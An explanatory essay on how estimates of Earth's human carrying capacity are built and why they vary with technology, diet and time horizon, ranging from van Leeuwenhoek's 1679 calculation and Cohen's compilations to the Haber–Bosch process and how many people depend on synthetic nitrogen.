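# Carrying-capacity estimates for future civilisations: why they change with technology, and whether a fixed upper limit can be stated

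## How a carrying-capacity estimate is built

The carrying capacity of a place is the largest population it can support, given a stated technology, consumption per person and length of time. Ecologists estimate it for deer, fish and grazing cattle. Demographers, biologists, physicists and philosophers have estimated it for humans, first for Earth and later for the Solar System and whatever part of the universe people might one day reach. More than eight billion people live on Earth today. Published estimates of how many it could support range from less than one billion to more than a billion billion billion, according to the population scientist Joel Cohen in *How many people can the Earth support?* (2017).

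In most carrying-capacity estimates, the estimator picks a resource, works out how much of it there is, and divides by the amount one person uses. Both numbers are hard to estimate because technology changes the supply and ways of living change how much each person uses.

### Where the term came from

The phrase "carrying capacity" began in shipping. The geographer Nathan Sayre, in *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity*, found its earliest use in an 1845 report by the US Secretary of State about a law under which the Republic of Texas taxed steamboats by the cargo they could hold. Earlier duties were based on registered tonnage, which made no allowance for the fuel and fresh water a steamer had to carry. In this original sense, carrying capacity is fixed because builders design it into the ship.

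In the 1880s writers on Australia and New Zealand began applying the phrase "carrying capacity" to pasture. One of them estimated in 1889 that land with less than ten inches of rain a year could carry one sheep per square mile for each inch. Unlike a ship's, a pasture's capacity changes with the weather, the grazing itself and the manager's work. Aldo Leopold, who did much to found game management in the 1930s, built a method on this in which the manager finds whichever kind of food or cover is short, supplies more of it, and then looks for the next shortage.

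Officials soon applied the idea to people, sometimes by force. In Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, the colonial agriculturalist William Allan calculated a permitted population density for each district from the amount of crop land needed to feed one person and the share of the land that people could cultivate. He concluded that 160,800 people would have to leave. Between 1942 and 1945 the administration moved about 52,000. His calculation held only for the farming methods then in use, and he assumed that white colonists would keep the land they had appropriated.

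Population ecology gave the term its mathematical form. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst wrote down an equation for a human population that grows fast at first and then levels off, and Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed derived it again in 1920. Ecologists call it the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

In the logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), N is the population, t is time, r is the unconstrained growth rate of a small population, and K is the size at which growth stops. While N is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N nears K, the term shrinks towards 0, and above K it turns negative, so the population falls. With r at 2% a year and K at 10 billion, a population of 1 billion adds 18 million people a year, one of 5 billion adds 50 million, and one of 9 billion adds 18 million. The American ecologist Eugene Odum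 named K "carrying capacity" in a 1953 textbook, and the term is still used.

K is a constant in the equation, which does not explain its size. Researchers can estimate K by fitting the curve to past censuses, as Pearl did for the whole world in 1936. Odum reported Pearl's result, that population would level off at 2,645 million in the year 2700 if the world's carrying capacity did not rise. World population passed that figure within a few years of Odum's book. Odum had warned readers not to predict with the curve unless they were sure that capacity would stay largely unchanged, and for humans it plainly had not. Some later models let K itself grow. Even for other species, it is unclear in many of the studies reviewed in *The flexible application of carrying capacity in ecology* whether the researchers meant a fixed quantity or one that varies over time.

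### The general formula

Most people who estimate human carrying capacity leave the growth curve aside and calculate the limit from resources. For one resource the formula is

N = S × e ÷ d

where S is the yearly supply, e is the efficiency of use (the fraction of the supply that reaches people in a form they can use) and d is the need per person, the amount that one person is assumed to use in a year. For food, as Cohen (1992), in *How Many People Can Earth Hold?*, sets it out, S is the area of arable land times the yield per unit of area.

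Where several resources matter, the estimator repeats the division for each one and keeps the smallest answer. The resource that gives the smallest answer is the binding constraint. For example, an island with enough food for 1,000 people, fresh water for 600 and firewood for 2,000 has a capacity of 600. A desalination plant that doubles the water supply raises the capacity only to 1,000, because food then becomes the binding constraint.

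This rule comes from farming. The German chemist Justus von Liebig popularised it in the nineteenth century as the law of the minimum: the nutrient in shortest supply, relative to the plant's needs, determines how much a crop grows. Cohen gives the example of a field short of nitrogen. Adding nitrogen makes the yield jump until phosphorus runs short, and adding phosphorus makes it jump again until the crop lacks water.

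People fit the law much less well than wheat does, and Cohen gives several reasons. People substitute one thing for another. Hong Kong, with more than 14,000 people to the square mile, does not depend on its own topsoil, because a place that cannot grow enough food can make computer chips and trade them for it. Resources also interact, whereas the formula treats each supply as independent. Heavy use of fertiliser raises the harvest but pollutes the water, so a gain in one quotient can lower another. People adapt by breeding new crops, changing what they count as food, and foreseeing some shortages. Cohen adds that population often grows fastest in poor countries with little food and slowest in rich countries with plenty, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that food sets human numbers.

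He even calls human carrying capacity "a specious metaphor" from animal husbandry. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the result as a constant of nature. It is a weaker criticism of the division itself, because a population cannot eat more food than there is, and the arithmetic is sound as long as the estimator states the inputs.

### One grain harvest and its many answers

Cohen's calculation for cereals shows how much the inputs matter. In 2017 the world's farmers were growing about 2.5 billion tonnes of cereals a year. Assuming that people need an average of 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories a day, he calculated that this harvest held enough energy for 10 to 12 billion people.

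A kilogram of grain holds roughly 3,500 kilocalories, so a person who eats only grain and needs 2,400 kilocalories a day eats about 250 kilograms a year. At that rate, 2.5 billion tonnes of grain would feed 10 billion people for a year.

According to Cohen, people ate 43% of the world's cereals in 2015–16, livestock ate 36%, and other uses, mainly industrial, took 21%. Counting only the grain people ate lowers the capacity to 4.3 billion. But livestock turn some of their feed into food. *We could feed 14.5 billion with today's cropland. Why aren't we?*, an article from the climate research organisation Project Drawdown, reports that livestock eat 40% of the calories from all crops and return 5% of the total as meat, milk and eggs, or one calorie for every eight they eat. At that rate, Cohen's feed grain supports another 450 million people, bringing the total to about 4.8 billion.

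An estimate based on cereals alone can fall below the number of people already living, which was 7.5 billion in 2017, because people also eat roots, beans, oils, sugar and fish, and many of their animals graze on grass. Counting every crop gives a higher figure. Project Drawdown's researchers estimated that the world's cropland grew enough calories for 14.5 billion people in 2020, with half of those calories available as food.

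Diet can instead enter the formula through the need per person. An estimator who also subtracts feed grain from the supply counts the same loss twice. If everyone gets a quarter of their calories from animal products, and each of those calories requires eight calories of grain (the low end of Project Drawdown's range for chicken and pork), the need per person rises from 250 to about 690 kilograms a year and the harvest supports 3.6 billion people. If the animal products are all beef, at 33 calories of feed per calorie, the need is 2.25 tonnes and the harvest supports 1.1 billion. If they are all milk, at 2.5 calories, it supports 7.3 billion.

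Researchers at Brown University's World Hunger Program had earlier made a similar calculation, which Cohen reported in 1992. The food production of the time, shared equally, could sustain 5.5 billion vegetarians, 3.7 billion people who took 15% of their calories from animals, or 2.8 billion who took 25%. These figures imply that each animal calorie took only four to five plant calories to produce, fewer than the eight assumed above. The conversion rate depends on the mix of animals and on what they eat.

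The estimate also depends on yield. On 4 December 2026 FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, forecast a cereal harvest of 3 billion tonnes for the year, which would supply 12 billion people at 250 kilograms a head. The OECD's *Cereals* projects an average yield of 4.2 tonnes per hectare in 2035 on about 763 million hectares, an area only 2% larger than now, giving a harvest of 3.2 billion tonnes. It projects 6.5 tonnes per hectare for maize. If every hectare of cereals matched that, the harvest would be about 5 billion tonnes.

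| What the calculation assumes | People supported |
|---|---|
| 2.5 billion tonnes, people eat all of it | 10 billion |
| 2.5 billion tonnes, people eat 43%, the rest counts for nothing | 4.3 billion |
| As above, with one calorie in eight returned from feed | 4.8 billion |
| 2.5 billion tonnes, a quarter of each diet from chicken or pork | 3.6 billion |
| 2.5 billion tonnes, a quarter of each diet from beef | 1.1 billion |
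| 3 billion tonnes (2026), people eat all of it | 12 billion |
| 5 billion tonnes (maize-level yields everywhere), people eat all of it | 20 billion |

The highest answer is about eighteen times the lowest, on almost the same cropland. The extremes are unrealistic because much cereal land is too dry or too cold for maize, and Project Drawdown's researchers acknowledge that nobody would eat all the crops now grown for feed and fuel, which would lack micronutrients and taste poor. But the middle of the table describes ordinary choices, which people keep changing. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) puts the fall in grain fed to livestock this season at 6.5 million tonnes, enough to feed 26 million people for a year by the arithmetic above.

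A larger study gave a similar spread. In 1983 three international organisations estimated how many people the land of 117 countries, excluding China, could feed in 2000. The estimate was 5.7 billion with simple farming methods, 14.4 billion with intermediate methods and 32.3 billion with the most advanced. The Yale economist T. N. Srinivasan objected that such figures had almost no economics behind them, since farmers will not invest in machinery, livestock and skills unless the returns are adequate. His objection applies to most estimates of this type, because they assume farmers use the technology available to them, when their actual choices depend on prices, credit and trade.

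### Distinctions that change the number

The assumption that estimators most often leave unstated is how long the population must be supported. A population can live for a while by running down a stock, and its size won't show that the stock is running out. Cohen gives the example of a field with 60 inches of topsoil, a crop that needs 18 inches for its roots, and a way of farming that wastes an inch a year. Harvests are normal for 42 years, and in the forty-third the roots reach bedrock. The field's maximum capacity is the population it feeds during the good years. Its sustainable capacity, the population it can support without running down stocks such as soil, fossil fuel or a stable climate, is lower, and could be zero if the farmer has no other way to work it. How much lower depends on whether somebody finds a substitute in time, and Cohen thinks neither ecologists nor technologists can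 say in advance which resources have one.

An estimate might count either the standing population, which is the number of people alive at one time, or total lives, which is the number who live over the whole period. Total lives also depend on how long the population lasts. If each life lasts 80 years, a standing population of 10 billion sustained for a thousand years comes to 125 billion lives, while 5 billion sustained for ten thousand years comes to 625 billion. If the limiting resource is a non-renewable stock, the standing population has no effect on the total. A stock large enough for a trillion person-years supports 12.5 billion lives, whether 10 billion people use it up in a century or 1 billion in a millennium.

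A capacity is also different from a forecast. Demographers forecast from births, deaths and the ages of people now alive. In the early 1990s, United Nations demographers calculated that the population would reach 694 billion in 2150 if fertility stayed at its 1990 level. They were compounding growth, and did not consider whether Earth could feed that many people. Similarly, a capacity of 12 billion does not mean the population will reach 12 billion, because families may choose to have fewer children long before any resource runs short.

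In a 1996 Rockefeller University press release, *How Many People Can The Earth Support?*, Cohen responded to the estimate of 694 billion people by saying that conventional agriculture could not feed so many because too little rain falls. This is a conditional bound, an upper limit that holds only while its stated assumptions hold, in this case rain-limited water and conventional farming. Engineers could remove these assumptions by desalinating seawater cheaply or making food without fields. A hard ceiling is an upper limit that no technology permitted by known physics could raise. Cohen holds that one must exist because Earth is finite, but also that no single number answers the question of how many people it can support. These claims are compatible because a person can be certain that a ceiling exists without having a good way to calculate it.

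In his 1992 article, Cohen put the yearly growth of all the world's plants, after their own respiration, at about 225 billion tonnes of organic matter. That would be enough energy for roughly 1,000 billion people if every other consumer of plants vanished and people learned to live on wood. This figure assumes that plants grow as they do now and that food energy has no other source, so it is not a fixed natural limit. In the same article, Cohen arrives at about 16 billion people by counting only land plants and assuming the consumption habits of the 1980s.

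### What to ask of any estimate

Five questions reveal most of the assumptions behind an estimate: which resource is limiting, how much each person needs, what technology is used, how long the population must be supported, and what would raise the figure. In Cohen's estimate of 10 to 12 billion people, the limiting resource is food energy from cereals, with protein, vitamins and water left out. The estimate assumes that each person needs 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories a day and that no grain is lost to livestock, fuel or spoilage. It uses the farm technology of about 2017 and covers a single year's harvest, so it does not show whether the soil, fertiliser or climate would allow the same harvest a century later. Higher yields, other crops or food sources that do not need fields would raise the figure.

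## Estimates for Earth from 1679 to the meta-analysis of 2004

The earliest entry in modern lists of carrying-capacity estimates comes from a letter that Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a Delft draper and self-taught microscope maker, wrote on 25 April 1679 to Nehemiah Grew, secretary of the Royal Society in London. The letter described the semen of cod and other animals. Leeuwenhoek judged that a speck of cod milt the size of a sand grain held more than 10,000 sperm. A whole milt measured about 15 cubic inches, or 15 million grains, which made 150 billion sperm in one fish. He suspected that this was more than the number of people on Earth, and to check, he roughly calculated how many people there could be.

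In *Brief No. 43*, Van Leeuwenhoek scaled up the population of the province where he lived. He used Dutch miles, fifteen to a degree, or about 7.4 kilometres each.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Great circle round the Earth | 5,400 miles |
| Diameter (7/22 of that) | 1,718 miles |
| Surface (22/7 times the diameter squared) | 9,276,218 square miles |
| Land (a third of the surface) | 3,092,072 square miles |
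| Inhabited land (two thirds of the land) | 2,061,382 square miles |
| Holland and West Friesland (22 miles by 7) | 154 square miles |
| Inhabited land divided by Holland | 13,385 |
| Times Holland's 1,000,000 people | 13,385,000,000 people |

The result works out at about 118 people per square kilometre everywhere outside the wastes. Van Leeuwenhoek did not believe it, remarking that the Earth "cannot well be so inhabited". He wanted an overestimate so that his comparison would hold if the sperm still outnumbered the people by more than ten to one. Later writers have read his figure as an estimate of how many people the planet could support, which he was not trying to find.

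The letters' modern editors note that Holland had at most 800,000 people in 1680 and that 154 square miles is too large an area. Overstating the population raises the calculated density, while overstating the area lowers it. If Holland had held 800,000 people on 100 square miles, the same calculation would give 16.5 billion.

Scaling up one place's population to the whole Earth makes sense only if that place is already as full as it can be and whatever limits numbers there also limits them elsewhere, as UNEP observed in *One Planet, How Many People?* (2012). Holland was not full in the seventeenth century. Nearly 7 million people now live in the two provinces that cover roughly the same area, and multiplying that number by 13,385 gives more than 90 billion. Seventeenth-century Holland also imported grain from the Baltic, so its density depended partly on thinly populated farmland that the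 calculation assumes is as densely populated as Holland.

### Cohen's collection

Joel Cohen gathered 66 estimates for a book in 1995, beginning with van Leeuwenhoek's. *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?* (Cohen, 2024) plots 65 of them, leaving out one of 10^16 to 10^18 people, whose author took the planet's ability to shed heat as the limit. Estimates from the second half of the twentieth century alone range from less than 1 billion to more than 1,000 billion. Half of the 65 lie between 4 and 16 billion. Many authors gave a range instead of a single figure, and the median is 7.7 billion using the low end of each range and 12 billion using the high end.

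The estimates show no upward or downward trend over three centuries, and they have become more scattered. Cohen points out that estimates of a constant of nature should converge over time. Measurements of the speed of light have converged in this way. In 1676 the Danish astronomer Ole Rømer showed from the eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons that light takes time to travel, and Christiaan Huygens used his observations to calculate a speed about a quarter too low. By the 1970s physicists' measurements agreed to within about a metre per second.

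Does the growing scatter prove that there is no constant to find? Not by itself, because people who measure a fixed quantity badly can also drift apart. Several things would widen the spread even if the true capacity never moved:

- Only a handful of the 65 estimates date from before 1900. The gap between the highest and lowest of a set tends to grow as the set grows, whatever the set describes.
- Later estimators used more elaborate methods, and UNEP notes that these brought in more factors whose values people can only guess. If someone multiplies three inputs, each of which could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the answer could be eight times too high or eight times too low.
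- Some authors had a point to make. Cohen considers some of the numbers more political than scientific, with high ones meant to show that population growth is no problem and low ones meant to show that there are already too many people.
- Biologists and economists start from different principles. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz observed that the two groups reach different, sometimes opposite, conclusions about how close the limits are (Keyfitz (1993), in *Are There Ecological Limits to Population?*, was writing for an audience that included both).

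After the food crisis of 1972, FAO estimated how many people the land could feed. *China's natural carrying capacity* (2026) reports that researchers in China adopted this approach and extended it to water, and that their work gave scientific support to the state's family planning policy.

Cohen concludes that either many of the published estimates are badly wrong or no single right answer exists. Telling these apart requires changing one assumption while keeping the method and data the same. The 1983 study of 117 countries did this with the level of farming, and its estimate rose more than fivefold between simple farming and the most advanced. Measurement error cannot explain that rise, because only the assumed level of farming changed, so the study is better evidence against a fixed capacity than the spread among published estimates.

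It is harder to explain why the estimates have not risen over time. Farmers get far more from a hectare than they did in 1679, so if capacity rises with technology, one might expect the estimates to rise too. One likely reason is that many early estimators assumed ideal farming instead of the farming around them. Another is that later estimators often allowed each person a more comfortable life, which raises the need per person and cancels some of the gain in supply.

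### Six ways of getting an answer

Cohen sorted the estimates into six groups by method. Some methods include technology and consumption as numbers that a reader can change, while others include them only implicitly.

Geographers refined van Leeuwenhoek's approach by giving each type of land its own density. In 1891, Ernst Georg Ravenstein allowed 207 people per square mile on some 28 million square miles of fertile land, 10 on 14 million square miles of steppe and 1 on 4 million square miles of desert, and arrived at just under 6 billion. His calculation has no separate terms for technology and consumption. The figure of 207 reflects a certain way of farming and a certain standard of living, and he kept it fixed.

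Other researchers fitted a curve to past population figures and read off where it levelled out. Pearl used this method in 1936 to get a limit of 2,645 million. It accounts for technology and consumption only through their effect on past numbers. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (2021), Pearl and others predicted a succession of ceilings, and world population passed every one. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted two thousand years of population estimates with a curve that had no ceiling and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, when there were about 8.3 billion people. The same kind of data produced a limit of under 3 billion in one case and no limit in the other because the type of curve chosen determined in advance whether there would be a limit.

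The most common method is to divide the supply of one resource, usually food, by the need per person. The German geographer Albrecht Penck wrote down the formula in 1925, and Cohen's figure of 10 to 12 billion people from the cereal harvest is a recent example. Technology determines the yield, and diet determines the need per person. The weakness is that the estimator chooses the limiting resource in advance. Wikenigma, an online catalogue of unanswered questions, quotes a 2020 paper on this point in its entry *Human population limits*. The researchers, from St Olaf College and the University of Oregon, criticise estimators for assuming which resource runs out first instead of solving for it, and conclude that nobody yet knows which one it is.

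Some estimators express several needs as an amount of one resource. In work of the 1960s and 1970s, the economist Colin Clark converted food and timber into the area of good farmland needed to grow them, and put the world's supply at the equivalent of about 10.7 billion hectares. Changing only the assumed consumption more than tripled his estimate of how many people Earth could support, from 47 billion at American levels of food and timber use (2,250 square metres per person) to 157 billion with Japanese food and Asian timber use (680 square metres per person).

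The ecological footprint, a later accounting system, also converts consumption into land. UNEP repeats an estimate that if everyone lived like the average American, people would need five Earths. With 7 billion people alive in 2012, one Earth would support 1.4 billion, about a thirtieth of Clark's figure for American consumption. Clark assumed that people would farm all usable land about as well as the best farmers did, whereas footprint accountants use actual yields and add land to absorb waste such as carbon dioxide. The 1.4 billion is an inference from their figures, which they describe as a record of past years and not a forecast of capacity.

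In 1981, Arthur Westing estimated separately how many people the world's total land, farmland, forest, cereals and wood could support at the levels of use found in actual countries. He arrived at about 2 billion people at an affluent standard of living and 3.9 billion at an austere one, when the population was already 4.5 billion. In an estimate of this type, technology affects the supply of each resource and consumption affects the need for it. The resource that is scarcest relative to need then sets the limit, as in Liebig's law. The calculation does not allow for substitution, such as building houses of brick where wood is scarce.

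System models address that problem by linking the resources. The modeller writes equations for how population, food, industry, minerals and pollution affect one another, then runs them forward in time on a computer. The best-known example is *The Limits to Growth*, which Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1972. In their runs the world economy tended to grow and then collapse. Better technology or larger reserves only delayed the collapse, and avoiding it required deliberate policies to halt population growth and stabilise consumption. UNEP gives natural gas as an example of the links. Manufacturers make nitrogen fertiliser from it, so its price affects the harvest, and anyone modelling the harvest must guess how soon somebody will find a cheap substitute. Technology and consumption therefore enter such a model at many points. This is more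 realistic, but a reader who doubts the result has many more assumptions to check. It is also hard to extract a single capacity from the output, which is a path through time.

### The meta-analysis of 2004

In *Reconsidering the Limits to World Population*, the Dutch environmental economists Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld carried out a meta-analysis of published limits. They pooled the results of earlier studies and looked for patterns, including patterns that follow from how each study was done. Their sample had 94 estimates from 69 studies, some of which gave more than one limit.

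Estimates ranged from half a billion to 10^21 people, according to UNEP. Spread over the Earth's whole surface, oceans included, 10^21 people would mean about two million on every square metre. Cohen puts the highest published estimate at a billion billion billion, or 10^27. That cannot be a number of people on Earth, since at 50 kilograms each they would weigh more than 8,000 times as much as the planet. The most likely explanation seems to be a mistake in the number of zeros.

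Van den Bergh and Rietveld took the median, 7.7 billion, as the best point estimate from all the studies together. They also gave bounds for particular assumptions, and with current technology these are 0.65 billion and 98 billion, as Cohen quotes them. Compared with the full range of estimates, assuming current technology raises the bottom only from 0.5 to 0.65 billion but lowers the top by a factor of about ten billion. The highest estimates therefore depend on technology that does not exist.

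Even with technology fixed, the upper bound is 150 times the lower, and that spread has to come from consumption, method and the choice of limiting resource. Food from ordinary cereals gives a capacity of about ten billion, while assuming that people can make all the food they want and are limited only by heat gives a figure at least a million times larger. In practice, the choice of limiting resource is hard to separate from assumptions about technology, because an author who picks heat has already assumed that engineers will have solved the problems of supplying food and water.

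Van den Bergh and Rietveld warned that the population demographers then expected for 2050 exceeded several of their estimates of the limit. World population passed the median estimate of 7.7 billion in 2019, and no general collapse followed. This is evidence against 7.7 billion as the most people Earth can hold for a time, but not against it as a sustainable capacity, which people can exceed for decades. The published estimates mix these two meanings of the limit.

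### What a median of estimates can mean

Doctors pool clinical trials because each trial measures roughly the same thing, the effect of one drug on one kind of patient, and the errors in different trials partly cancel. Carrying-capacity estimates do not meet that condition. Ravenstein and Clark were answering different questions, so the midpoint between their estimates does not answer either one.

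The median of the published estimates depends on who chose to publish. Ten new papers by authors worried about overpopulation would lower it. The table of cereal estimates in the previous section has the same problem. Its seven estimates range from 1.1 to 20 billion, with a median of 4.8 billion. That median comes from the row that counts the grain people eat plus what livestock return from their feed, but the assumptions behind it are no truer than the others. Adding two rows with higher yields would raise the median to 10 billion without any change in actual fields or diets.

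The median of the 94 estimates in the 2004 meta-analysis and the lower of the two medians in Cohen's 1995 collection are both 7.7 billion. This agreement is not independent support for the figure, because the two collections cover much of the same literature. Cohen's other median, 12 billion, comes from the same papers as his 7.7 billion.

The median is a useful summary of authors' views, showing that a typical author, making typical assumptions, put the limit somewhere near the number of people now alive. It is also a sensible average, since a single estimate of 10^21 would raise the mean of 94 figures to about 10^19. A median of only those estimates that assume the same technology, consumption and length of time would be better evidence of how many people Earth can support, and the bounds that van den Bergh and Rietveld gave for current technology are a step in that direction.

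Cohen (2023), on one slide of his debate introduction *Background to the IUSSP Debate*, calls the estimates more political than scientific, then says that half of them lie between 4 and 16 billion, so that humans "have entered a zone of concern". This is not quite consistent, because if the estimates are mostly political, their middle half is a poor guide to danger. There may be good reasons for concern at 8 billion people, but they have to come from evidence about soil, water and climate.

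### Capacity as a probability

Cohen concluded in 1996 that human carrying capacity is "dynamic and uncertain" and depends on choices that people have yet to make. Natural constraints and human choices also affect each other. A decision to burn coal creates a climate constraint, and a water constraint can lead people to build desalination plants. In 1995 Cohen had published equations in which carrying capacity grows as the population grows. In The New York Review of Books he argued that over the next half-century people were less likely to meet absolute limits than hard trade-offs between population size, wealth, the environment and things they value.

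Cohen lists eleven questions that anyone must answer before an estimate of carrying capacity means anything. Several concern what people want: how well they mean to live, how much inequality they will accept, and whether they prefer parks or parking lots. Others concern politics, trade, family life, technology and the state of the environment. The least obvious concerns stability. Cohen supposes that Earth could support only 1 billion people during an ice age. People could then always keep to 1 billion, or let their numbers rise to 8 billion in each warm period and fall back in each ice age. Facts about the planet alone don't determine which of these is its carrying capacity.

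Cohen goes further and doubts that the idea has much scientific content. He would rather ask what people need to do in the next 25 years to improve the lives of those already here and those about to be born. His doubt applies fully to a number given without conditions, but it seems too harsh on the conditional figures, because others can check and correct a claim such as "This harvest, on this diet, feeds this many people for a year."

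The questions about stability, risk and time lead to another of his proposals, which is to estimate the probability that a given number of people could live at a given standard for a given time. Suppose, for example, that the world's harvest feeds 10 billion people in an average year, that it varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, that each year is independent of the last, and that nobody stores any grain. The largest population with a 95% chance of never going short of food would then be 9.2 billion for a single year, 8.7 billion for ten years, 8.4 billion for a century and 8.1 billion for a thousand years. The land and farming are the same in each case, so the figure falls only because the period is longer.

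A real calculation would be more complicated, since drought years tend to cluster and governments keep reserves. But statisticians can at least measure the variation in harvests from records. There are no past records from which to estimate the odds of cheap fusion power by 2200, or of most people giving up beef, so anyone who supplies such odds is stating an opinion as a number, and the capacity calculated from them depends on that opinion.

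UNEP describes a way to plan without those odds, which Steven Popper and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed for long-term policy. They use a computer to search for plausible futures in which a policy would fail, and prefer a policy that does tolerably well in most of the plausible futures to one that does best in the future they think likeliest. UNEP's example is schooling for girls, which would be worthwhile if technology raises the limit, because it trains inventors, and also if technology does not, because women with more schooling tend to have fewer children.

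## Food supply and synthetic nitrogen

Nitrogen fertiliser is the clearest case of people raising a limit on the food supply. Plants need nitrogen to make protein. The air is 78% nitrogen, but most plants cannot use it in that form because the bond between the two atoms in each molecule is too strong. They can take it up only after the molecule has been split and its atoms combined with hydrogen or oxygen, a process called fixing. Lightning fixes a little nitrogen, and bacteria, some of which live in the roots of clover, peas and beans, fix much more.

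Before the twentieth century, farmers added nitrogen to their fields by growing legumes in rotation, ploughing them in, and returning manure and other waste to the soil. Smil (2002), in *Nitrogen and Food Production*, estimates that these methods could supply at most 120 to 150 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, and only where crops grow all year round. Chinese farmers in the early twentieth century averaged about 50 kilograms, which fed 5.5 people per hectare on an almost entirely vegetarian diet.

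### Crookes's warning

In September 1898 the British chemist William Crookes told the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the world was running out of wheat. In his *Address of the President before the British Association*, he counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters". At 4.5 bushels each for food and seed, they needed 2,324 million bushels a year, but the latest harvest had come to 1,921 million. Stocks left over from earlier good years had hidden most of the gap. He reviewed the wheat-growing countries and concluded that they could add at most 100 million acres to the 163 million already under wheat. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, the new land would give 1,270 million bushels, enough to cover the existing shortfall and feed another 230 million people, which was the population growth he expected by 1931.

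Crookes proposed raising wheat yields with nitrogen. At Rothamsted, an English research farm, a field sown with wheat for thirteen years without manure averaged 11.9 bushels an acre. Over the next thirteen years, with about 560 pounds of sodium nitrate an acre each year and some other minerals, it averaged 36.4. Each extra bushel had taken about 23 pounds of nitrate. At that rate, raising the world average from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre would take 12 million tons a year. The only large source was a strip of desert in northern Chile, which exported about 1.2 million tons a year. Crookes described using the Chilean deposits as "drawing on the earth's capital" and thought they might last fifty years at a million tons a year, but only four at 12 million.

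The remaining source was the air. Chemists already knew that a strong electric spark makes nitrogen burn, and Crookes calculated from a laboratory experiment by Lord Rayleigh that one kilowatt-hour would yield 74 grams of nitrate. He told his audience that Niagara Falls could supply all the power required. But by his own figures, making 12 million tons a year would take about 19 gigawatts of continuous power, several times what the falls could provide.

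The wheat shortage that Crookes predicted for 1931 did not happen. Farmers had so much wheat that the price collapsed. Synthetic fertiliser had little to do with this, because farmers did not use it on a large scale until after 1950. Crookes got the date wrong mainly because he underestimated how much land could grow wheat. Farmers now harvest it from about 540 million acres, twice the most he thought possible. In a later edition of *The Wheat Problem*, Crookes (1917) reported that factories were fixing nitrogen commercially, and complained that wheat yields had hardly risen in twenty years. He was right that a lack of nitrogen held yields down. Since farmers began using synthetic fertiliser widely, the world average has risen to about 54 bushels an acre.

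His limit also depended on what he counted as food. He calculated a shortage only of wheat, dismissing maize, rice and millet as inferior. He worried that what he called the Caucasian race would lose its place to peoples who did not live on wheat.

### The Haber–Bosch process

Factories in southern Norway were the first to fix nitrogen from the air for farmers on a commercial scale, using electric arcs, but the method takes a great deal of power. At the rate Crookes quoted, an arc uses nearly 300 megajoules for each kilogram of nitrogen. The German chemist Fritz Haber found a cheaper way, and filed a patent on it in October 1908. He combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia:

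N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia, turning four molecules of gas into two, so high pressure favours the reaction. It is very slow when cold, but heat pushes it back towards the separate gases. Haber used an iron catalyst at a moderately high temperature and recycled the unused gas. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, turned the laboratory apparatus into a factory by 1913. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, Sutton, Galloway and colleagues, 2008) puts the energy needed at 32 megajoules or more per kilogram of nitrogen, about a ninth of what the arc process used.

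The hydrogen used to make synthetic ammonia comes mostly from natural gas and coal. Farmers used less than half a million tonnes of nitrogen in manufactured or mined fertiliser in 1900, about 80 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen a year by the late 1980s, and around 115 million tonnes a year now. According to Erisman and colleagues, the number of people supported by each hectare of arable land rose from 1.9 to 4.3 over the century to 2008. Germany also used ammonia to make explosives in the First World War after the Allies cut off its supply of Chilean nitrate, and Erisman and colleagues link synthetic nitrogen to between 100 and 150 million deaths in twentieth-century wars.

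### How many people depend on it

Smil estimated that about 40% of humanity depends on the Haber–Bosch process. Synthetic fertiliser supplied 44 to 51% of the nitrogen that crops received in the mid-1990s, and crops supplied about 85% of the nitrogen in people's food, either directly or through livestock. His estimate is roughly the product of these two shares.

As a check, he asked how many people farmers could feed with the methods of 1900. In that year they fed 1.625 billion people from 850 million hectares. The same yields on the 1,500 million hectares in use a century later would feed 2.9 billion, or 3.2 billion with fish and grazing animals. On the richer average diet of the 1990s, they would feed 2.4 billion. With about 6 billion people alive, the share dependent on synthetic nitrogen would be roughly half if everyone ate as people did in 1900, and 60% on the 1990s diet.

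Erisman and colleagues estimated that synthetic nitrogen fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008. They assumed that better seeds, machinery and other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000 even without extra nitrogen. Assuming a 50% rise instead lowers the share for 2000 to about 30%. Later figures are similar. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) gives a range of 40 to 50% across the published estimates, and Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* gives 3.8 billion people, half the world. The estimates agree partly because they share much of their method and data.

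Without synthetic nitrogen, farmers could have obtained more nitrogen by growing more peas, beans and clover, but in the late nineteenth century western European legumes yielded less than half as much as cereals, and people tend to eat fewer legumes as they get richer. Manure would not have been enough either, because it only returns nitrogen that crops have already taken from the soil. This supports the view that a world without synthetic nitrogen would hold far fewer people, though nobody can say how hard farmers and plant breeders would have tried without it.

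Dependence on synthetic nitrogen is also uneven. Smil calculated that rich countries could cut their fertiliser use by half or even two-thirds and still eat adequately, because they use much of it to grow animal feed and grain for export. For at least a third of humanity, in the most populous poor countries, fertiliser makes the difference between malnutrition and an adequate diet. Mingolla and Rosa (2025), in *Low-carbon ammonia production is essential for resilient and sustainable agriculture*, count 1.8 billion people who rely on imported fertiliser or on imported gas to make it. If that trade stopped, those people could not be fed at home, however large the world's total supply.

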